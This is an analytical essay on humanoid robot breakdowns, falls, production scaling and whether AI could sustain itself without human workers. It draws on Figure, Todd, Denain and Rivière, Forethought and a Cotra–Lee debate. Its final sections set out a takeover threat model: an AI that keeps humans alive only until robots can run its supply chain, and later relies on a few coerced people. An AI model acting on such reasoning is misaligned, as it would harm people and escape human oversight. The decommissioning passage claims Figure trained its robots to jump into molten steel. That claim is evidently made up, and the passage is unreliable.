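Factory deployments should show how often robots break down, but there is little published evidence. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in South Carolina, in which the older Figure 02 robot loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. The robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation. Figure aimed for over 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but Assembly Magazine notes that the company didn't publish how well the robots did against those targets.

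Each car took three parts, so 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is roughly one car every 150 seconds, slower than the target of one every 84 seconds. Waiting for the assembly line could explain part of the difference.

Figure reported few hardware failures, with the forearm failing most often. It blamed tightly packed parts, the need for the wrist to move in three ways, and heat. In its Figure 03 robot, it removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. This is a reasonable fix, but only long use can show whether the new wrist lasts.

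### Figure's 200-hour livestream

In 2026 Figure broadcast a much longer test. Three Figure 03 robots took turns at a conveyor belt, finding the barcode on each package and putting the package down with the barcode underneath. The company had planned an eight-hour shift but let them run for 200 hours. According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, they handled 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds. In an earlier ten-hour contest, an intern had beaten a Figure robot by 12,924 packages to 12,732.

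Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said its humanoid robots had no failures in a livestreamed warehouse test, but he didn't count small errors such as dropped packages. Particle News' *Figure AI's humanoids run 24 hours autonomously in livestreamed warehouse test* mentions brief pauses and occasional resets, and says a robot with a problem would walk off for maintenance while another took over. Adcock's claim may therefore depend on what Figure counts as a failure. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* notes that the results come from the company's own broadcast.

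Some viewers suspected that people were secretly steering the robots, partly because one robot touched its head as if adjusting a headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* found this unconvincing. Whether the viewers were right matters for judging Figure's software but hardly affects what the stream shows about endurance, because motors heat up and cables wear the same way whoever is in control.

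A better objection is that the job was easy on the robots. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports the doubts of the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who said the robots were doing only a small part of the work of package sorting. The robots also stood in one place and lifted packages they could quickly turn over, which strains the legs and back far less than unloading a truck.

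Two hundred hours is also not very long. If robots failed at random once every 67 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of getting through 200 hours without a failure, so a perfect run can't rule out a failure rate that high. If each failure then meant waiting eight hours for a technician, a robot would be out of service about 11% of the time. The livestream is good evidence that humanoids can do light, repetitive work for days with spares at hand, but it provides little evidence about heavy work or a robot's second year.

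### Falls

A walking humanoid needs working motors to stay upright. Sensors in its torso measure which way it is tipping, and software adjusts its joints hundreds of times a second to keep it balanced. Cutting the power is the safe response to an emergency for most machines, but it can make a legged robot fall and cause an accident.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that people walk with springy muscles and tendons, while most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct a stumble, which puts a lot of energy into the legs. If the robot falls anyway, that energy can swing a metal leg into someone nearby.

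He argues that small humanoids give people a false sense of safety. If a designer doubles every dimension of a robot, its volume and therefore its mass grow by 2³, or 8 times. Brooks says that the energy grows eightfold as well. This is right for limbs that move at the same speed as before, because their energy of motion is proportional to mass. But it understates the energy of a fall, which also depends on how far the robot drops:

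energy of a fall = mass × gravity × drop in height

A robot scaled up to twice the height has 8 times the mass, and its centre of mass falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. A robot scaled up to be 50% taller has 3.4 times the mass and hits the ground with 5.1 times the energy.

Real robots don't follow this rule exactly, because designers can make a tall robot slimmer. The G1 weighs 35 kilograms and races in a class for robots up to 1.4 metres tall, while Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and is 1.9 metres tall. If the centre of mass is halfway up, a falling G1 releases at most about 240 joules and Atlas about 840. A person of Atlas's height and weight would release as much energy, but the robot is more dangerous because its body is hard and its motors may still be driving its limbs as it falls.

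Agility keeps its working humanoids inside safety enclosures, but plans to let them work near people by making them slow down or stop when someone approaches. A commenter from Agility replied to Brooks that motors can now imitate springs, and called two years a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. 1X makes its home robot light and flexible, but families with young children can't join this year's trial. Regulation may add to the delay. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

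### Working around the limits

Companies can avoid many of these problems by using wheels instead of legs if their robots don't need to climb stairs or cross rough ground. A robot on a wheeled base stays upright when it loses power, and it costs less to design and build. Wheels reduce overheating only if the motors no longer have to hold the robot up. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) tested a robot with wheels at the ends of its legs, and under the manufacturer's control software it still stopped because a hip motor overheated.

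An arm bolted to the floor needs no battery. A reader who commented on Understanding AI's article added that such arms are easier to build and repair, take up less space and need less training data. But they can't move from place to place, so someone or something has to bring the work to them. This is practical on a production line, but not for fixing a pipe under a customer's sink.

Spare robots can cover for those that are cooling, charging or broken, as they did in Figure's livestream. A G1 with a 33% duty cycle needs two others to keep one job going without a break, and the extra expense depends on the price of each robot. But human workers need cover too. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while that G1 could work 56 if it recharged during its rests, and one with a 60% duty cycle could work about 100. Overheating therefore makes robots more expensive, but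 they aren't necessarily worse value than people if they work about as fast and don't wear out too soon.

Robots could also take over some of the repairs. Atlas already changes its own battery, and Boston Dynamics makes it from modules that customers can replace on site after the company certifies them. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all the limbs can be replaced within minutes. A robot might learn to replace limbs sooner than to fold laundry, because designers can give every limb the same rigid fittings, shaped for a robot's gripper.

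Replacing whole modules avoids difficult repairs, but it requires a stock of spare parts and a factory that makes them. Someone also has to deal with the worn module or throw it away. When Figure retired its Figure 02 robots, it wanted to keep other people from getting its custom parts. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) explains that taking each robot apart would have taken technicians so long that it would have delayed the next model, so the company trained the robots to jump into molten steel instead.

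An employer can keep many robots working with a few human technicians, but self-sufficient AI would have none. Its robots would have to find faults like Agility's loose cable, make replacement parts, and keep the power grid and data centres running.

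## How fast robots could be built in large numbers

Even if robots could do most manual work, factories would still have to make enough of them. Companies have so far shipped only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, while billions of people do physical jobs.

The number of robots built affects how soon AI could replace most manual workers. It also affects how soon AI could survive without people, because that would take a very large workforce of machines. It hardly affects whether AI can outperform people at a task, since one robot is enough to show that it can.

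### Shipments and prices in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies ship. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 for the same six months, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

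The counts for the third quarter agree more closely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates 16,500 humanoids, up 347% on a year earlier, with about 97% from Chinese makers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figure as just over 16,000, bringing Counterpoint's total for the first nine months to more than 38,000. Growth has been faster than some professional forecasts. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for the whole year, but Chinese makers had probably passed that number by the end of September.

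Prices vary enormously:

| Robot | Listed or reported price |
|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | from $4,900 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 |
| AgiBot X2 Neo | $25,600 |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 |
| AgiBot A2 Lite | $44,560 |
| Agility Digit | about $200,000 |

The market analysts IDC estimate that companies shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, for about $440 million in revenue (CGTN, 2026), so the average humanoid sold for roughly $24,000. But Digit, which has the longest record of paid work, costs about eight times as much.

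Simple extrapolation from these figures gives very different answers. A quarterly 16,500 amounts to 66,000 a year, and a billion a year is about 15,000 times as many. The time needed is:

years = log(1,000,000,000 ÷ 66,000) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If output doubles every year, this takes 14 years. If output grows by 347% a year, which multiplies it by 4.47 each year, this takes about six and a half years.

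Neither number is a forecast. Yearly doubling is a round assumption, and an industry that makes a few thousand robots can quadruple its output far more easily than one that makes a hundred million. The answer also depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. Counterpoint expects growth of 210% for 2026 as a whole, which would lengthen the six and a half years to eight and a half. Most buyers today don't want humanoids for manual work, so their purchases are a poor guide to what would happen if the robots could do it.

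### How cheap robots could become

Many products follow a learning curve, in which the cost of each unit falls by a roughly constant percentage every time cumulative output doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)ⁿ

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), applied this to humanoids. He started from a cost of $100,000 and output of about 10,000 a year, and assumed that cost falls by 20% per doubling, as it did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings:

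$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

The result depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in cost per doubling. Todd mentions estimates for other industries of 5% to 40%, which would give costs of about $60,000 and $600 after ten doublings. The starting cost is also doubtful. The average price in 2025 was a quarter of it, but a learning curve describes a product that stays the same, and a small Unitree is a different product from Digit, rather than a cheaper version of it.

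Todd thinks the price could fall further, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car. It might reach $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay expensive. Brooks guessed that prices might fall only fourfold, because robots can't shrink as circuits did. Prices for four-legged robots support Todd's view. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) report that Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. Those models may do less, but shrinking was clearly not the only way to make robots cheaper.

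If a $10,000 robot worked day and night for three years, its purchase price would come to about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds a third of the price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hourly cost, and 3 cents an hour for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects software to become about three times as efficient every year, which would cut that to just over a cent in six years. He concludes that a robot would eventually cost less than $1 an hour and perhaps less than 20 cents.

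No current humanoid works day and night for three years. If a robot could work only 33% of the time, like an overheating G1, its purchase cost per working hour would triple. Maintenance may also cost much more than Todd allows. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of his estimate, one participant calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would need 22 times as much maintenance as an ordinary one, costing about 220% of its price every year. At that rate, maintaining a $10,000 robot that ran constantly would cost about $2.50 an hour. Employers in rich countries would still find this very cheap if the robot did the job as well as a person.

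### Converting car factories

If robots were that cheap and that capable, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion a year. He estimates by weight how many the car industry could make:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots

The 50% allows for losses in switching from cars to robots. Carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War, so Todd thinks production could reach about a billion robots a year in under five years, though he says it could also take much longer. Without the car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion if it doubled annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years.

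Weight is a crude measure of manufacturing effort, because a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. After participants in the discussion pointed this out, Todd agreed that he should have allowed another factor of two.

Comparing factories by floor space leads to a much bigger correction. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year and that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of what Todd calculated from weight. The robot figure is uncertain because it assumes that Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000. Later factories might make more robots per square foot, since a robot is much smaller than a car, but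 they would have to make about ten times as many to match Todd's estimate.

### Kokotajlo's one-year guess

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, expects production to grow much faster if superintelligence directs it. In the same discussion he guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, most of them much more sophisticated than today's.

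He first considered what people could do alone. Combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in a year or two early in the Second World War, so he supposed that a similar effort might multiply robot output by ten every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. But by his own account, aircraft production then slowed to doubling about once a year. If robot production slowed in the same way, reaching a billion would take about 15 years, because output would still have to double more than 13 times after the first tenfold increase.

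Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would be faster because it would need less experience on the job. It could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, and within a week produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan might take six months. The first robots could stay plugged into the wall, do some jobs at half speed and wear out after a year, as long as they could replace factory and construction workers.

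He also notes that SpaceX seems to get things done about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so better management can evidently speed up work a lot despite physical bottlenecks. He expects superintelligence to be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk as Musk is ahead of typical competitors, and unlike Musk it could copy itself. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, which would cut his own estimate from five years to one.

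Under the refitting plan, production reaches a million robots a year after six months, then has to grow another thousandfold in the next six to reach a billion. The comparison with SpaceX gives little support for growth that fast, because both rocket companies could buy metal, machine tools and electronics from existing industries, while anyone making a billion robots a year would have to enlarge those industries too. Kokotajlo called his numbers "wild guesses". He also takes seriously the possibility of tiny machines that build almost anything, which would make ordinary factories a poor guide to the maximum speed.

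### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière's study is the most detailed of these estimates. It assumes that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots.

They first looked at how production of complex goods responded to sudden demand. A factor of 2 in this table means that output doubled in a year:

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
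|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots become very useful at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would bring it to 10 to 30 million a year. Commercial demand for robot workers could be stronger than the demand in any of the table's cases, but wartime governments had the power to order whole industries to change what they made.

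Denain and Rivière next checked what factories and suppliers could manage. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. A new factory in the West usually takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can be quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000, which is manageable.

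The tightest limit is on reducers, the precision gearboxes between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40. Six of these are planetary reducers, used in joints that carry heavy loads such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year:

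3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Robot makers could build no more than that even if they bought the entire supply. It is about half of what Kokotajlo's imagined plan would produce after six months. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production.

Other parts would limit production less. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force on a joint and the joint's position, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

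Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold. But dexterous hands could use up much of the increase. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers adopt similar designs, each robot may need three times as many reducers or more. The robots best suited to replacing people at most manual work could therefore be the hardest to make in large numbers, unless good software lets robots do that work with simple grippers.

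The study reaches these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030, after a surge in demand from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable; 5–10 million plausible; over 15 million if things go unusually well |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable; 8–15 million as a central estimate |
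| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | no range in the study; its accelerated growth rates imply about 3–8 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million at wartime growth rates |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable; 300–500 million ambitious |

The range for humanoid robots is lower than the range from the historical comparison alone, because much of 2028 would be spent building factories. Drone production can grow sooner. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year.

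Whether this would be enough depends on what the robots are for. In Asterisk, Lee suggested that AI might become intelligent enough to be self-sufficient within ten years but still lack bodies, and Cotra replied that the question would then be how many robots are needed. Ten million humanoids working at human speed for 100 hours a week would do as much as 25 million full-time employees. That could transform an industry, but it is only about 1% of the labour of two billion manual workers.

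### The industrial explosion

The number of robots could grow much faster once robots built more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) calls this process an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages. The process would start later and go more slowly than an explosion in AI software, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but would need years to make millions of robots.

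In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how, which might also give AI a good deal of power over them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises them as they work and reorganises the factory based on what it observes. Forethought estimates that this could double each worker's output, triple firms' productivity by making them as well run as the best, and double the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs. Together, these would increase physical output roughly tenfold. This estimate may count some gains twice, since the best firms do well partly because they employ better workers.

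Robots and other machines then replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until together they can reproduce the whole network, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take.

One estimate of how fast robot production could grow compares the value of factories' physical capital with the value of what they make. American manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so if they made nothing but more capital, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. But much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and fuel, and a dairy, for example, can't easily switch to making machine tools.

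The other method calculates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the cost and lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, while cheap AI engineering might shorten it to about one. Forethought's main estimate is about a year, though the appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

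Growth would speed up as experience made robots cheaper. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same workforce can double its numbers in half the time. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before this happens, with three doublings as the figure for the economy as a whole. Todd's 20% learning curve implies almost the same, since cost halves after 3.1 doublings. With a first doubling time of one year, each set of three doublings takes half as long as the set before:

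3 years + 1.5 years + 0.75 years + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years, so some physical limit must interrupt the growth before then. Most of the increase comes very late. Starting from about 60,000 humanoids, the first nine doublings would take five and a quarter years and bring the total to about 30 million. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the number would reach infinity in two years, and if it halved after every five doublings, in ten years.

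The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small objects are generally faster to make, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought considers days or weeks a reasonable guess at the fastest possible doubling time for robots. Flies show that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but they can't build industrial equipment such as turbines, and Forethought admits that such animals may be too limited a model for machines that must rebuild an economy.

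Forethought also extrapolated learning curves to the point where robots would use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The middle estimate of the doubling time there was a few hours, and the most favourable was less than a second. The most favourable estimate is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust learning curves over a billionfold increase in production.

### What could slow production

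Forethought acknowledges that one kind of machine or infrastructure could hold back an entire industrial explosion if it improves slowly and has no substitute.

Battery production could limit how fast robots are built. Todd reports a suggestion that a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production, but that seems too high. With the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery of Figure's latest humanoid, a billion robots would need 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours, while Denain and Rivière put current battery production at 2 billion. Production would have to more than double, or more than triple if each robot had a spare battery. Another participant in the discussion was more worried about neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and about computer chips, because demand from data centres already strains the chip supply.

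A reader commenting on Todd's article argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Carmakers depend on layers of suppliers across whole regions, and a shortage of one memory chip can stop the assembly line. The reader compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which specialists assemble largely by hand, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate is too pessimistic for today's humanoids, since AgiBot alone had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It may be right for robots with much better hands, which would need finer parts and longer calibration.

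Demand is weak for robots that can't do much. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 18% went to manufacturing and warehouses. Counterpoint had earlier forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. For that to happen, industrial customers would have to start buying very quickly. IDC (2026) forecasts sales of just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, a third of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable if robots become useful by the end of 2027.

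Weak demand today doesn't refute estimates that start by assuming capable robots. But it gives suppliers little reason to expand in advance, so they could be unprepared for a breakthrough in software. Robots might instead improve gradually, with each new ability attracting a few more customers, in which case orders wouldn't surge as they do in wartime. Todd adds that some employers may insist on robots that are safer than people, and that a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs.

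For jobs that never change, factories may also prefer specialised machines such as robotic arms, which the world already makes in far larger numbers than humanoids. But a factory full of arms still needs people to install them, deal with unusual jobs and fix what breaks. A participant in the discussion of Todd's estimate said that perhaps 80% of the passengers on flights to Monterrey, Mexico, were technicians, many of them on their way to service machines in the highly automated plants packed into the east of the city.

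## Whether AI could sustain itself without human workers

AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, with electricity from power stations that people operate and supply with fuel. An AI that killed these workers would soon lose its electricity. Any AI that has a goal of continuing to run therefore has a reason not to destroy humanity, at least until machines can do the workers' jobs.

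### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI that could outlive humanity and keep copying itself. This AI includes the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. Being able to do the work people do now isn't enough to make AI self-sufficient. If AI could run power stations but companies had never let it, the robots it needed might not be in place when people disappeared.

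To keep running without human workers, the AI would have to repair its power lines, its cooling systems and the buildings that house its chips. It would also have to replace parts as they wear out. To make even one new chip, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines.

The AI could begin expanding by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it could make no more efficiency gains, it would need more chips, data centres and power stations. In the long run it would also have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

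None of this work has to be fast or cheap. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep an industry producing without people. Farming is far from adequacy. Tractors have raised harvests enormously, but without farm workers the tractors would sit idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra's next milestone is parity, when losing the machines would slow an industry more than losing the people. After that comes supremacy, when output would rise if the people left.

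To sustain itself, AI would need to be roughly adequate at everything that goes into producing and running AI. In one way this is less demanding than outperforming people at every task, because a robot that takes a whole day to replace a cable is good enough if cables fail less than once a day. But the machines must do every essential job, including those that no company found worth automating.

### The forecasts

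Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. In their Asterisk debate, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects AI to become adequate at AI research first, within a couple of years, then reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Those systems could probably learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making from far less data than today's AI needs. After that, companies would mainly have to install AI in enough places and build enough robots. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because its companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can.

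Lee thinks building and installing the robots would take much longer. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. So the two would still disagree even if such a prototype already existed.

Part of this gap comes from how many robots each has in mind. Denain and Rivière's highest plausible estimate for the end of 2030 is ten million humanoids a year, if demand surges. At that rate, factories would need ten years to make 100 million, but they could make the millions of bodies Cotra mentions for an AI civilisation of reasonable size in a year or less.

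Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robots' bodies were as good as people's and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs and output become predictable once mass production has begun, but he was more worried about repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, however cheap it was to make. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture a hand that can heal itself.

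### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as bringing parts to a fixed robot arm or unloading a self-driving truck. This is cheaper than buying humanoid robots that do everything, and it hardly reduces output, so companies have little reason to replace their last workers. A self-sufficient AI would have no people to do these remaining tasks.

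This is why Lee treats humanoids as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If humanoids take over a growing share of jobs, he can imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

The work that machines can't do is also scattered across the world. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines there can't.

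Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that automating a chip factory could be very profitable, but the factory depends on thousands of suppliers with less to gain from automation. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take on these jobs together, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at once. If she is right, nobody needs a separate business case for automating each mine and crawl space. Her answer depends heavily on how well the robots generalize, since the leftover jobs are the ones that earlier machines couldn't do.

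### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee's other main doubt is whether AI would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew is tacit knowledge, which they never wrote down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular fault.

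Cotra gave two replies. The first was that companies will want to automate this work because it is valuable, so they will train AI on it while there are still experts to learn from. The second was that future AI may learn well enough to do without the experts, using textbooks and trial and error.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has had trouble transferring such knowledge to its factories in the United States. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that the first, which opened in Washington State in the 1990s, took four years to run normally, and that its profit margins stayed 20% to 25% below those in Taiwan on identical products. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled staff to install equipment at its newer site in Arizona, and that labour problems delayed full production there from 2024 to 2025.

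TSMC solved much of the problem by moving people. It sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026), and brought over construction firms that had built its factories in Taiwan. By October 2024, the share of working chips in Arizona's early production was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that this comparison is skewed in Arizona's favor, because Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process and Arizona was mostly making small chips, which are easier to make without defects.

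An economist writing in the Taipei Times (2024) found that what chipmakers learn from experience belongs more to the firm than to any one generation of chips, so a new factory can do well if it draws on its parent company's experience. This counts against the idea that the knowledge can't be moved out of Taiwan. But the Arizona factory got its knowledge from experts who could come and help, and an AI could get little help of this kind if the parent company no longer existed.

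Cotra's first reply avoids this problem if AI spends years working beside those experts. Lee questioned whether chipmakers would bother replacing the workers, since doing so might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answered that it would let them build more factories, which matters because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports her argument, as TrendForce lists labour shortages among the company's main obstacles there in 2026, and many of the Taiwanese engineers' postings are about to end.

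A self-sufficient AI would have to learn the suppliers' trades as well as how to run the factory. TSMC purifies its own gases in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on an outside supplier, Linde. A breakdown at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the Arizona factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The factory's profit that quarter was $1.4 million, down from $140 million the quarter before. TSMC relies on suppliers in Taiwan too, where its managers boast that they can get anything they need within an hour.

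### How many people AI needs

AI would be self-sufficient once it needed no people, but Cotra thinks earlier milestones may matter more for policy. She guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems, though nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI.

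She asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI told them. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he added, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

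Cotra explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still said no, because the leftover jobs are in so many different places. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose AI needs 20 million workers today and robots take over 99.99% of their work:

20,000,000 × 0.01% = 2,000 workers

But suppose also that the remaining work is spread over 10,000 sites, each of which needs somebody present at all hours. At 40 hours a week each, it takes 4.2 workers to cover one site:

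10,000 × 4.2 = 42,000 workers

Automating more of the work at each site wouldn't reduce the second number until robots could do all of it. The AI could manage with fewer people if most faults could wait for a travelling technician, as they do in Monterrey.

Whether an AI needs millions of human workers or only thousands determines how much of society it would have to preserve. Millions of skilled workers need farms, hospitals and schools, and they could bring the AI down by refusing to work. A few thousand could live in a small town. Cotra says that at that stage "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough, which would leave everyone else with much less protection.

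### Keeping the computers running

Large computing clusters fail often. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 graphics chips (GPUs) was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), though automated recovery kept the training productive more than 90% of the time.

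There are now newer figures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later training job at Meta, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of more recent chips. At eight GPUs to a server, the rates are:

| Cluster | Record | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | about 3.8 |
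| Meta, later job, about 32,000 GPUs | reported as a rate | 2.3 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | about 4.9 |

Lablup's count includes machines that had only slowed down, so its rate isn't strictly comparable. Larger clusters stop more often even if each server is just as reliable. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

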